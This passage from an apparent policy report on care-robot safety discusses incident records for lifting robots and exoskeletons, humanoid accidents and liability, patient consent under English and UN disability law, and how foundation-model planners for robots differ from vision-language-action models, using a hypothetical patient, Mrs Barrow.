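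Consumer product law covers many robots that are not medical devices. In Japan, the Consumer Affairs Agency publishes reports of serious accidents, and a government institute, NITE, analyses their causes. In *福祉用具の安全な利用を推進するための調査研究事業* (2012), the Techno-Aid Association, a foundation for assistive equipment, attributed about 60% of serious accidents to misuse, carelessness or a poor match between user, equipment and surroundings. These categories are poorly suited to robots that use a learned policy. If Mrs Barrow stiffened and the robot gripped her too hard, an investigator might record a poor match, even though the learned policy determined how hard it gripped.

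Miyazaki City in Japan received 728 incident reports from its care services in the 2023 financial year. It sorted them into types such as falls (304), medication errors (196), and pressure, contact or friction (32), but had no category for machines. If a robot dropped someone, the city would probably count it as a fall.

| Route | The robot drops Mrs Barrow and breaks her hip | A carer finds a skin tear the next day |
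|---|---|---|
| Medical device report | Required once the maker learns of it | Probably not required |
| Consumer product report, for a non-medical robot | Probably required | Probably not required |
| Care-home incident report | Yes, as a fall, perhaps without mentioning the robot | Perhaps, as a contact injury or "cause unknown" |
| Court papers | Only if someone sues | Very unlikely |
| News | Possible | Very unlikely |

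If a patient lives at home, a skin tear might appear only in their nurse's notes, even though skin tears are probably the injury a lifting robot would cause most often.

### Fractures in exoskeletons

FDA's *TPLC*, which summarises the history of each type of device, has a separate category for powered exoskeletons. It lists 17 reports from 2021 to 2025, with five in the first three years altogether and six in each of the last two. Six reports carry the code for bone fracture, two for limb fracture and one for hip fracture. One report can carry several codes, so between six and nine of the 17 involved a broken bone. Other reports mention chest pain, a blood clot, an abrasion and fire.

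The causes are much less clear. Seven reports carry a code meaning that nobody identified a problem with the device or its use, and four carry the code for insufficient information. These codes don't rule out the exoskeleton as a cause, because its motors can break a weak bone even when they perform a planned movement correctly. Failure First, a website about robot failures, describes a MAUDE report from September 2024 in which a ReWalk began its standing-up sequence and the user's shin bone broke as the user stood up.

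*Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events During the Use of Stationary Gait Robots* summarises an earlier review by He and colleagues, which searched both MAUDE and published studies. The review found malfunctions, skin damage and two fractures, both attributed to misalignment. If an exoskeleton's knee hinge sits too low, for example, each bend pushes the leg in a direction the knee cannot move.

*Risk and adverse events related to lower limb exoskeletons* compared public reports with the risks the FDA had identified. It concluded that earlier literature had not considered fracture, and that researchers often overlooked skin damage as minor although it was common. Of 15 studies in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, five did not report whether any adverse event had occurred. In another, programming errors in the exoskeleton caused two people to fall a total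 of three times, and an overhead tether caught them. A third person fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches, which the researchers stopped using.

The FDA also lists two exoskeleton recalls. ReWalk's maker, listed under its former name, Argo Medical Technologies, issued one in 2021, and the French company Wandercraft issued the other in 2025. Both are Class II, the middle of three levels of seriousness. The list doesn't give the reasons, so other robot makers can't learn from it what to fix.

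### Near misses in Japanese care homes

For *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業* (2021), a study funded by Japan's health ministry, Mitsubishi Research Institute sent questionnaires to 1,517 facilities that used care robots, and 639 replied. In the previous year, 29 of them (4.5%) reported at least one accident involving a robot in which someone needed a doctor, and 89 (14%) reported at least one near miss. The survey counted bed sensors and talking companions as robots, along with lifting and walking aids, and most of the cases involved sensors.

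The facilities that gave numbers reported about 72 accidents and 369 near misses, or roughly five near misses for each accident. Heinrich's law, a rule of thumb from factory accidents that the institute cites, would predict ten. That rule is crude and may not hold in care homes, but the shortfall fits the institute's warning that staff may miss minor events. Staff at one facility said that a transfer aid sometimes bumped into the toilet door or a wheelchair, but they did not count such slight bumps as near misses, even though one could open a wound on the arm of someone as frail as Mrs Barrow.

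About two weeks after a care home installed a bed sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets up, a resident fell out of bed and broke a bone. Staff were not yet used to the buttons, and the sensor was not running at the time. The home also concluded that it had put the sensor in the wrong room, because staff could not get there quickly enough after an alert.

Another home fixed the cause of a near miss. Staff answered an alert and found the resident already standing. The sensor had worked as designed, but staff had chosen a setting that sends the alert only after the person leaves the bed, and the alert arrived about five minutes late. The home then changed its guidelines to require staff to match the settings to each resident, and its robot committee now checks them.

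The institute's companion casebook, *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), contains 27 edited examples, some very similar to Mrs Barrow's transfers. In one, a transfer aid dragged a resident's buttocks across the bed because the carer had stopped the lift before its full height and not checked that the person was clear of the bed. The casebook recommends learning the correct procedure and keeping the instructions in view. For a robot that lifts by itself, the better remedy would be to measure the clearance and block sideways movement until the person is off the mattress.

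Another near miss involved a bath lift that lowered a resident whose arm was hanging down on the side away from the carer. The resident's hand nearly got caught between the seat and the tub. This is the same kind of hazard as trapping Mrs Barrow's weak arm, and it arose while a person was operating the lift.

Facilities seldom pass these lessons on to manufacturers. Only 7.7% of the facilities told manufacturers about near misses, and 84% had no manual for accidents involving robots. Of the 23 manufacturers that replied, only ten had ever heard from a facility about an accident or near miss. One home names the robot in its accident reports to the authorities so that officials know robots are in use.

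People have also died in accidents with ordinary powered equipment. The Techno-Aid Association collected 75 publicly reported accidents with care equipment from April 2023 to March 2025. Twenty-two involved powered scooters, and 17 of those were fatal. One person died after becoming trapped in the frame of a powered bed.

### Humanoids in public

Most records of injuries from humanoids are news reports about performances. In March 2026, four humanoids were doing martial arts on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, China. A boy climbed over the safety barrier to touch them, and a robot's leg struck him. Liu Xiaocheng, who works in robot rental, told Legal Daily that the robot could not interrupt its routine in time after receiving the command (*机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*, 2026). The rental company paid the boy's medical costs.

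It would also matter in care if a robot couldn't stop. If a robot lifted Mrs Barrow by replaying a recorded movement, as AIREC did with its mannequin, it might keep lifting her while she reached for the bed rail.

In November 2025, a humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip during a demonstration. Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) reports that staff had misjudged the safe distance, and that the museum and her parents took more than nine months to settle. A former rental worker told Yicai that a quick learner could master a common robot in an hour or two, and that operators needed no licence.

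Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD told Yicai that many humanoid robots have no emergency stop button, because a sudden stop can make them fall and running over to press the button puts a person in more danger (*机器人出事故谁担责？乌镇峰会聚焦具身智能安全*, 2026).

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also alleges that it rejected some of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot*, 2025). Figure says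 it fired him for poor performance, according to The Rundown Robotics.

*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports a former employee's claim, made in a lawsuit, that the Figure 02 robot exceeded the force needed to break a skull during testing. This is one side's account in an employment dispute, and the reported claims do not include an injury to anyone receiving care. Any robot strong enough to lift an adult could probably produce that much force, so the allegation matters mainly if nothing reliably limited the force near people. The alleged result became public because the employee sued, which suggests one way outsiders may learn of a company's internal force tests.

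### Who is liable when a robot hurts someone

In March 2024, a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, knocked down a running child under four and cut the child above the left eye. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan, saying that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it met its safety duty and that the child's guardian had also been careless, so it ordered the restaurant to pay half the loss. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the judge advised other businesses to put up clear warnings, plan robot routes sensibly, maintain the machines and train staff.

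Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in the same article, says that a robot cannot be liable in China. An injured person can claim from the maker or seller if a defect caused the injury, or from the operator of a public place that neglected its duty of safety. Proving which of these happened is difficult because companies hold the logs and technical data, while the injured person may have only a video of the injury. Zheng suggests adjusting the burden of proof in highly technical cases.

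China's Supreme People's Court addressed part of this problem in September 2026. Its opinion on AI disputes confirms that makers and sellers are liable for defective AI products, and lets people ask a court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves. Such a request would help Mrs Barrow's family only if the log still existed and showed which policy was running. Zhang Li, another law professor, wants accident reporting for humanoids in public spaces, including care homes.

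Luo Sikai, a lawyer, told Yicai that traffic police issue a finding of fault after a car crash, but there is often no trusted third party to do this after a robot accident. He added that insurers have almost no past claims on which to base their prices. A care home therefore cannot yet use the insurance premium to judge how risky its lifting robot is.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

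reports = number of uses × risk of harm per use × share of harms reported

MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports, doesn't record how many times a device was used or what share of harms people reported, so *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device* warns against using it to establish rates. For example, six injury reports for a lifting robot could reflect very different risks. If the robot made 60,000 transfers and people reported every injury, the risk was one in 10,000 per transfer. If it made only 6,000 transfers and people reported one injury in ten, the risk was one in 100.

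Trends in exoskeleton injuries can be misleading. BEUDAMED counts 12 injury reports from July 2024 to the end of 2025 and two from the previous two years, which it displays as a 500% rise. But Lifeward, which makes ReWalk, says the share of its users worldwide with fractures fell from 3% to 0.3% between 2020 and 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Lifeward's ReWalk Exoskeleton Shows Zero Fractures in German Users Since 2018*.

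Both could be right if many more people started using exoskeletons or reporting injuries. BEUDAMED also covers every maker and every kind of injury. But Lifeward's German result of no fractures among 97 people is weaker than it sounds, because the 95% upper bound on the fracture rate is about 3%, the same as the company's older global figure.

The counts are even harder to interpret for robots that learn. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the fields of a MAUDE report, including the device's name, the dates and two written descriptions, but the list has no software version. The policy version would appear only if someone wrote it in a description. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes a single problem category for software that covers both written programs and AI systems, so counting by category would not separate a bad grip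 caused by a learned policy from an ordinary programming mistake.

A robot may also have changed by the time someone notices an injury. If it updates itself on Sunday and a carer finds a bruise on Monday, either version could have caused it. To tell which, the maker would need the logs from both days, a copy of each policy and whatever the robot had stored in its memory.

### What a useful report would contain

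An invented report on a tear in Mrs Barrow's forearm shows what an investigator would need.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time and step | 14 May, 08:12, as the arms withdrew | Finds the right part of the log |
| State of the robot | Policy version 31, two days old; grip limit 40 N; stored preferences attached | Identifies what acted |
| Sensor log | 34 N on the forearm while the robot's arm slid 6 cm | Shows that the force limit held but the skin was dragged |
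| Her condition | Thin skin, little feeling in the weak arm | Allows comparison with the people in earlier tests |
| Harm | 3 cm tear, healed after 24 days | Records severity, including harm that develops later |
| Human response | Carer pressed stop after two seconds | Shows whether supervision worked |
| Use so far | 8 earlier transfers on this version, about 530 since January | Helps turn counts into rates |

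The maker would also have to publish the total number of transfers for each version. A robot could record some near misses automatically, such as every command that its safety filter blocked and every time a carer pressed stop. These records wouldn't depend on a carer deciding to report a bump, but they would miss any harm that the sensors cannot detect.

Since May 2026, Hangzhou's rules have encouraged companies to give each robot a code and record its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. For a robot that learns, the record would also need to include every change to its control policy.

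### Few robots or poor records

None of these records describes an autonomous robot injuring someone while lifting, feeding, dressing or washing them. One explanation is that hardly any such robots are in use. AIREC has lifted only a mannequin, the feeding arms on sale follow fixed movements, and the humanoids entering homes mostly do housework. Mitsubishi Research Institute struggled to find near misses for types of robot that few facilities owned.

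There is also strong evidence for the other explanation, poor recording. Incident forms leave out the machine involved, makers rarely hear about near misses, and carers dismiss small bumps. Private registers fill few of these gaps. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* comes from a register that accepts cases backed by an official document or by reports from two independent news sites. A skin tear in a bedroom is unlikely to lead to either.

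No such injuries have been recorded so far, probably mainly because the robots are little used, since injuries do appear in the records of machines that people use more, such as exoskeletons and carer-operated transfer aids. Low use will become a less plausible explanation as the robots become more common. A hundred lifting robots, each making four transfers a day as in Mrs Barrow's routine, would make 146,000 transfers a year. Even if they tore skin only once in 10,000 transfers, they would cause about 15 tears a year, and an empty record would then suggest that nobody was recording them.

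## Consent and vulnerability: interviews, ethical analysis and law

A robot could move a patient from bed to wheelchair without injuring her while she said "no" throughout, and injury reports would not record her refusal. Consent also affects physical safety, because someone who doesn't want to be lifted may twist, push or grab the bed rail.

### Four separate agreements

Mrs Barrow might have to decide whether to join a trial, have the robot in her home, let it touch her on a given occasion, and let a company record her or train a policy on the recordings.

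| Decision | Why another agreement does not settle it | How she can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a trial | She may like the robot but not want researchers to study her | Leave the trial |
| Having the robot at home | She may try it in a hospital but not want it beside her bed at night | Have someone take it away |
| Being touched this time | She may want to get up at eight but not at noon | Say no or pull away |
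| Recording and training | She may accept the lift but not a film of herself undressed | Stop the recording, though deleting it does not alter a policy already trained on it |

She can spend days discussing the first two decisions with her daughter. The decision about touch comes up 1,460 times a year, and she has a few seconds to make it each time. Recording goes on in the background, so she may not realise there is anything to decide.

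Consent to one kind of touch doesn't cover another. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies legal ideas of consent to robots. In one of its examples, a head waiter asks a guest "may I?", the guest holds out his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. The same gesture would not have allowed the waiter to pat him down. Similarly, if Mrs Barrow holds out her good arm for a lift, she hasn't agreed to have her face wiped afterwards.

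### How English law treats capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires carers to assume that a person has capacity unless it is established that they lack it. Carers must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove a lack of capacity.

The test of mental capacity applies to one decision at one time, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't determine the result. Mrs Barrow may well be able to decide at eight in the morning whether she wants the robot to lift her, because she has to remember the explanation only long enough to choose. But she may be unable to decide whether a company can train a policy on video of her, because she would have to weigh future uses that she cannot picture.

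If she cannot make a decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, that person must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. A decision about joining a trial can wait until she is thinking more clearly, but a trip to the toilet can't. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a public guide, adds that her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values count, as do the views of people close to her.

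The decision-maker must also consider whether something less restrictive would work just as well, such as a ten-minute wait or a hoist operated by carers Mrs Barrow knows. The Medical Protection Society notes that a person's best interests may require an option that is not the least restrictive. For example, leaving Mrs Barrow in bed involves no force but could cause a pressure injury.

The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that the Act protects carers from being sued for battery if they meet its conditions. Among other things, carers must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that what they are doing is in that person's best interests. A nurse who starts the robot lifting someone can hold such a belief, but if the robot starts by itself at eight o'clock, it is unclear whose belief would count.

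### The UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) puts more weight on support. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on states to adopt supported decision-making in place of substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides in a person's best interests. If real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences.

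Mrs Barrow might get support from a daughter who knows that her mother goes quiet when frightened and says yes to strangers out of politeness. The daughter would interpret her mother's reactions and help her express a decision, but would not decide what is good for her.

A recent British ruling also gives more weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity, although it concerns confinement rather than touch. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, people in care who lacked capacity generally counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content. Referrals to authorise such arrangements rose from 13,700 in the year before that decision to 332,455 in 2023/24, according to figures from the court quoted in *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026).

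In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. It held that someone without legal capacity may still give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement by expressing wishes and feelings. The person must be aware enough to know, and communicate, whether they are happy with their living arrangements.

The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability charities reacted with alarm. There is an obvious danger that assessors will mistake resignation for contentment, and that people will lose the right to a court review as a result. The ruling does not allow a carer to treat a smile as consent to being lifted. Under the ruling, nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about what a person feels, and this rule would suit a robot too.

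### The morning she pulls away

At eight o'clock the nurse explains the lift, and Mrs Barrow nods and holds out her good arm. Halfway to the wheelchair, she pulls the arm back and says "no".

If she still has capacity, she has withdrawn her consent, and the nurse can't overrule her because the choice seems unwise. But the robot can't let go of her in mid-air. It should take her to the safe surface it can reach soonest, then let go.

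If a patient has forgotten what is happening and can no longer decide, the rules on restraint apply. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, restraint includes using force to do something that a person resists, and restricting someone's movement whether or not they resist. The carer must reasonably believe the restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The Act's official notes give the example of putting a seat belt on someone in a car, so a robot's arms around a patient would probably count as restraint even during a calm lift.

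Holding Mrs Barrow until she is over a bed or chair clearly meets both conditions, because she would otherwise fall. Carrying her on to the wheelchair when the bed is closer, because breakfast is ready, probably doesn't meet them.

The UN convention and English law would lead to the same action while she is in the air, but they differ more once she is safely down. A nurse considering her best interests under English law might decide that she has been lying still for too long and try again. A nurse following the convention would try to find out what she was objecting to, such as the robot's cold arms, pain in her shoulder, or getting up at all. A good nurse would ask this under English law too, so the two approaches conflict mainly when her wishes remain clear and following them would harm her health.

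A pattern of refusals should carry more weight than a single refusal. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) quotes a judge who placed confinement cases on a spectrum, from people who were settled, to a person who objected occasionally and changeably, to people who objected strongly. If Mrs Barrow pulls away every morning, her nurse should reconsider whether to use the robot at all.

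### What the robot should detect

Mrs Barrow might refuse by saying "no", pushing, stiffening, grabbing the rail or crying out. Some of these signs are ambiguous, so a robot could mistake a spasm, such as the ones that made Henry Evans clench his hand, for a refusal. It could also mistake a lack of resistance on Mrs Barrow's weak side for willingness, because she cannot pull away on that side.

Suppose she objects to one transfer in 20, or 73 a year. A detector that catches 90% of her refusals would miss about seven. If it also gave a false alarm in 10% of the other transfers, it would produce about 139 false alarms a year alongside 66 correct ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

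Before the lift, the robot should wait for a clear yes and treat doubt as a no, since a false alarm only means asking the patient again. While she is in the air, a false alarm could send her back across the gap for no reason. The robot could instead respond to a doubtful sign by slowing down, alerting the nurse and heading for the nearest safe surface, which would do little harm if she had only coughed.

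The robot could give her another chance to object by raising her a few centimetres and holding her there for five seconds while the mattress is still beneath her. With 1,460 transfers a year, these pauses would add about two hours.

Sarathy and colleagues also distinguish weaker kinds of consent. *Apparent consent* means that someone reasonably but wrongly believes a person agrees, as when a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure without knowing that the patient hates being touched. This belief no longer excuses anyone who knows about the objection. If the robot's log shows 20 earlier refusals, the care home should make sure a new carer sees them.

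*Reluctant consent* is harder to detect. In the paper's example, a taxi passenger says nothing when the driver takes a route that brings back a past trauma, but may look away from the window or close their eyes. A patient who goes silent and looks away as the robot approaches may also be consenting reluctantly. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it offers no evidence of how well a robot could recognise such signs.

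### What residents and care workers want

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a proposed robot that would remind nursing-home residents about therapy and walk them there. They recruited 23 people at one home: five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, people said what mattered to them in each of the robot's tasks, then chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards. The researchers also held two focus groups and showed residents a real robot in one of them.

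They identified 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy came up much less often. The researchers attribute this partly to the task, in which autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused therapy.

Everyone agreed the robot should accept a refusal. But every group except the residents wanted it to try to motivate the person first, and staff wanted it to tell them about refusals. One therapist said staff always try at least twice, and doubted whether a robot could tell when to stop. A robot that asked Mrs Barrow twice more after every refusal could wear her down within a week.

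The groups differed more when safety was at stake. One carer said some residents should not walk back alone, because they could not judge the danger. Residents wanted to choose which of the robot's services to use, and one did not want to deal with the robot every day. One resident thought it was enough for the robot to knock before entering, while another expected it to ask permission. A single setting for the whole home would therefore ignore some residents' wishes.

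Five residents of one home cannot represent older people in general, and the robot escorted people rather than lifting them. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked about lifting, but their respondents were 298 people with experience of healthcare work in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The respondents watched videos of four kinds of robot and rated their usefulness on a seven-point scale. The lifting robot scored 4.7 in the US and 5.2 in Mexico and Chile, about 0.3 points below robots that delivered supplies or measured vital signs.

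That gap is small, and most ratings were positive. The written answers help to explain the gap. Some respondents feared the robot would hurt or drop someone, and one thought patients might lose dignity if a machine moved them. Many were sceptical about using robots with psychiatric patients and children, who might not understand what the machine was.

Some patients see dignity differently from care workers. In *WeHelp* (2024), a 70-year-old woman who used a wheelchair after a stroke said she found it embarrassing when an unfamiliar carer took her to the toilet and would be more comfortable with a robot. This is one person's view, but it shows why care workers can't speak for patients about dignity.

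### Agreeing to touch

*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested touch with 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88. Each walked beside a wheeled humanoid in four ways: without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its arm. In the contact conditions, the robot held out its arm, asked the person to take it, and waited until they did.

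Participants rated forearm contact 8.9 out of 10, no contact 8.6, holding the wrist 8.5 and linking arms 7.4. Linking arms kept people closest to the robot and gave them the least room to move. It also had the worst average score on every question about safety, comfort and trust.

The researchers conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to no contact. The overall ratings support this only weakly, because the gap between 8.9 and 8.6 is small and holding the wrist scored below no contact. People rated forearm contact highest, but one measure of skin conductance suggested it was slightly more stressful than no contact. A robot that relied on skin conductance to detect discomfort might misread someone who was happy to be touched.

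The study is a useful model for asking permission, because the person starts the contact and can end it by letting go. Mrs Barrow can't do either during a lift. The study also excluded people with cognitive impairment, so it doesn't show whether someone with dementia would understand the robot's request.

### Applying guide words to ethical hazards

*EHAZOP* uses HAZOP's guide-word method to look for ethical harms. Its seven guide words (more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never) describe how a robot's functions and features might differ from what the user expects.

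Its developers tried the method on Ari, a humanoid that can remind people to take medicine, offer video calls and suggest exercises. They had time to discuss only the last two functions and the robot's physical design. They listed 21 ethical hazards, two of which they could not find in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. One of these two was that users might begin to doubt their own feelings because the robot kept suggesting they were lonely.

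The word "more" also led to a problem with consent. Ari monitors faces and movement, and a user who agreed to this might since have forgotten. Mrs Barrow could easily forget that the robot has a camera, so a signed form would be little evidence of what she knows now.

The same guide words can uncover problems with a lift. "Early" might mean that the arms slide under her before she has answered. "Opposite" might mean that she pushes the robot away and it grips her more tightly, because its policy treats the push as a loss of balance. "In addition" might mean that it records her during the lift, which a hazard analysis that considered only injuries could miss.

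The trial is weak evidence that the method works, because all five participants were the paper's own authors. They acknowledge the possible bias and propose a larger study with a more diverse group. Someone with dementia, or a relative who sees them every day, might notice hazards that the researchers would miss.

### Remote operators and recordings in the home

Remote operators, like those 1X plans to use for Neo at first, complicate consent because a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras or steering its arms. The woman interviewed for *WeHelp* preferred a robot in the bathroom because no stranger would be there, but that reason would no longer apply if a remote operator were watching through its camera.

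Mrs Barrow would therefore need to know when someone is connected, who it is, and whether they can move the robot or only watch. A light on the robot might be enough for some users, but she may not remember what it means. A better default would be to block remote access while she is washing or undressed, unless she or someone entitled to act for her has agreed to it.

A complete ban on remote access could be dangerous. If the robot stalled in the middle of a lift and the nurse couldn't release the resident, a remote operator might be able to help most quickly. The care home could agree on emergency access in advance, limit it to getting her down, and tell her family each time someone used it.

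An operator may also react too late or misjudge what she wants. If the video delay, the operator's reaction and the returning command together take one second, an arm moving at 10 cm per second will travel 10 cm after she pulls away, so the robot itself has to detect the pull. Judging her wishes through a camera is harder still. In the case that Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes, a very experienced assessor had not been able to meet the woman concerned, and a social worker thought this had kept the assessor from fully understanding the situation.

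Recordings affect other people in the home too. Zhong and Schmiedel found that all three relatives disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. Staff wanted it to report residents' physical and mental condition, but one resident expected anything they told the robot to stay confidential. A robot can't do both, so residents need to know beforehand what it will pass on.

A maker could ask separately for permission to keep a safety log and for permission to train on the data. A log of forces, joint positions and the policy version would help explain a skin tear without storing a picture of the patient. Training may need video, which is far more intrusive. But if makers train only on data from people who can consent for themselves, their policies will learn little about how people with dementia move.

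The Institution of Mechanical Engineers has called for national guidelines on consent, data and human oversight for home care robots. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* summarises its report, which found no clear UK framework for regulating socially assistive robots in homes.

### When the robot changes after she has agreed

Suppose a woman agrees in March to let a robot assist her, and by June it has learned to move in ways that nobody showed her. It seems wrong to treat her earlier agreement as covering whatever the robot learns to do.

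However, patients never consent to every detail of their care. Nurses also learn better ways to lift, and patients don't sign a new form each time. Asking Mrs Barrow to consent to every monthly update would probably teach her, or her daughter, to say yes without listening.

A sensible compromise is to ask for consent again when a change would matter to the person. The original agreement can reasonably cover a one-centimetre shift in the robot's path to the wheelchair. A new agreement is needed before the robot starts rolling the person onto her side, touching a new part of her body, sending video to a new company or accepting remote control. Whether a change matters also depends on her history. If she has asked carers to avoid her shoulder, a new grip there is a major change for her, even if the engineers consider it minor.

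### When refusing costs too much

Mrs Barrow may accept the robot because she would otherwise have to lie in a wet bed. Her consent would then be better evidence of a staff shortage than of her wishes.

The same is true of human care, and refusing a machine may be easier than refusing a tired nurse. But people can also feel obliged to a robot. One resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study preferred to return from therapy alone to avoid burdening the robot too much.

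A person who depends on care can still give meaningful consent to a robot's help, but whether she does depends partly on what other help is available. If two carers with a hoist can reach her within 20 minutes, she can refuse the robot and still get up. If the care home bought the robot to cut its night staff, refusing it at three in the morning means going without help. A care home that claims its residents use the robot willingly should therefore record how long people wait for help after they refuse it.

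### Research with people who have dementia

Leaving people with dementia out of robot trials protects them only while the trial lasts. If care homes later use the robot with them, they will face its risks without a research team watching for harm.

In English law, the Mental Capacity Act permits research with people who can't consent if an approved ethics committee agrees and the project meets strict conditions. It must concern a condition that affects them, and there must be reason to think that a study limited to people with capacity would be less effective. The project must also either offer them a possible benefit without a disproportionate burden, or seek knowledge about their condition or its care at negligible risk. For each person, researchers must consult someone who knows them.

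A lifting trial would almost certainly carry more than negligible risk, so it would need to offer participants a real benefit, such as getting out of bed more often. Researchers could reasonably test the robot first on people who can consent, then admit people with dementia, with a loose hoist sling in place to catch them.

The Act also protects *assent*, the willing cooperation of someone who cannot give legally valid consent. Under the part of the Act titled *Persons who lack capacity*, the person's interests must outweigh those of science and society. Researchers may not do anything the person appears to object to, including by showing signs of resistance, except to protect the person from harm or reduce pain or discomfort. This exception would let the robot finish lowering Mrs Barrow after she pulled away, but not complete the transfer to collect data.

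Section 33 of the Act, *Additional safeguards*, requires researchers to withdraw without delay any participant who indicates in any way that they want to leave the project. A pull on the arm might mean "leave the trial" or just "not now". Before the trial, researchers would need to agree with someone who knows the participant on how to tell the difference.

Respecting these refusals will also affect a trial's size and results. A trial that needs 21 people for a year would have to recruit 30 if three in ten left near the start. The people who stayed might be calmer and easier to lift than those who left, so the injury rate could look too low. Researchers should report how many people objected and what those people were doing at the time.

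### Whether a refusal counts as a safety signal

Existing safety work treats some refusals as safety signals. Patients can stop MammoBot by voice, and the analysis of the dressing robot covered users who change their minds. But MammoBot's hazard ratings set no limit on how often the robot may miss a request to stop. ISO 13482 has no requirements for consent, and its rules on stop controls don't help someone who refuses by stiffening or turning away.

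Detecting a refusal fits the definition of a safety function, because missing one raises the risk of harm. If the robot carries on while Mrs Barrow is twisting, she could tear her skin or fall. A detector that misses seven refusals in 122 hours of lifting a year fails about once every 17 hours of lifting. Performance level d requires a safety function to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The comparison is rough, since performance levels mainly cover breakdowns and not misread behaviour, but such a detector is still far from the reliability that engineers normally expect.

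The maker could use both simple devices and software to respond to refusals. A stop button for the carer and a sensor that reacts to a strong pull are simple enough to build and test as safety functions. Software that interprets faces, voices and stiffening could add protection, but the safety case shouldn't rely on it to catch every refusal.

Mrs Barrow's safety case could then include the claim that the robot will not start a lift she is refusing and, if she refuses partway through, will continue only to put her down safely. To support this claim, the maker would need tests based on how people with dementia actually refuse care, including by going quiet. Her nurse would also have to check that Mrs Barrow refuses in ways the robot can detect, and check again as her dementia progresses.

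## Tests of robots run by foundation models

So far Mrs Barrow's robot has had one job, moving her between her bed and her wheelchair. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, and companies hope it will let a robot attempt almost anything a person asks. Mrs Barrow could say "help me sit up" to such a robot even if nobody had tested that task or checked it for hazards.

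### Two ways to carry out "help me sit up"

In some robots, a language model plans by choosing from a fixed list of skills, each with its own controller. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SayCan, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each available action is to help with the task. If the model gives "raise the head of the bed" 50%, "pull the patient up by the hands" 40% and "fetch a pillow" 10%, the robot raises the bed. A slightly different description of the room might reverse the top two, and the robot would then pull the patient up, which can injure the shoulder if a stroke has weakened the arm.

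Wu and colleagues' system, E²-CARE, divides the work further. A language model removes irrelevant parts of the robot's map, such as the bathroom during a meal. A conventional planner then puts the robot's skills in order. Finally, the language model adds rules for carrying out each skill, and the safety filter enforces them.

A vision-language-action model needs no list of skills and turns the words "help me sit up" directly into movements.

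| Step | Planner with fixed skills | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | May mistake what she wants | May mistake what she wants |
| Deciding what to do | Writes a plan, such as "raise the bed, then support her back" | Need not write a plan |
| Setting the details | Picks a number, such as a bed angle of 45 degrees | Leaves them implicit in the movement |
| Moving | A separately tested skill applies the force | The network's own output becomes force |

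A planner writes its plan as text, so a mistake can be caught before the robot starts the skill that would carry it out. Software can reject a bed angle outside the permitted range, and a nurse can read the plan. A vision-language-action model controls the robot's movements directly, so the first sign of a mistake may be pressure on Mrs Barrow's shoulder. Her protection then depends on the force limit, the safety filter and whoever is in the room.

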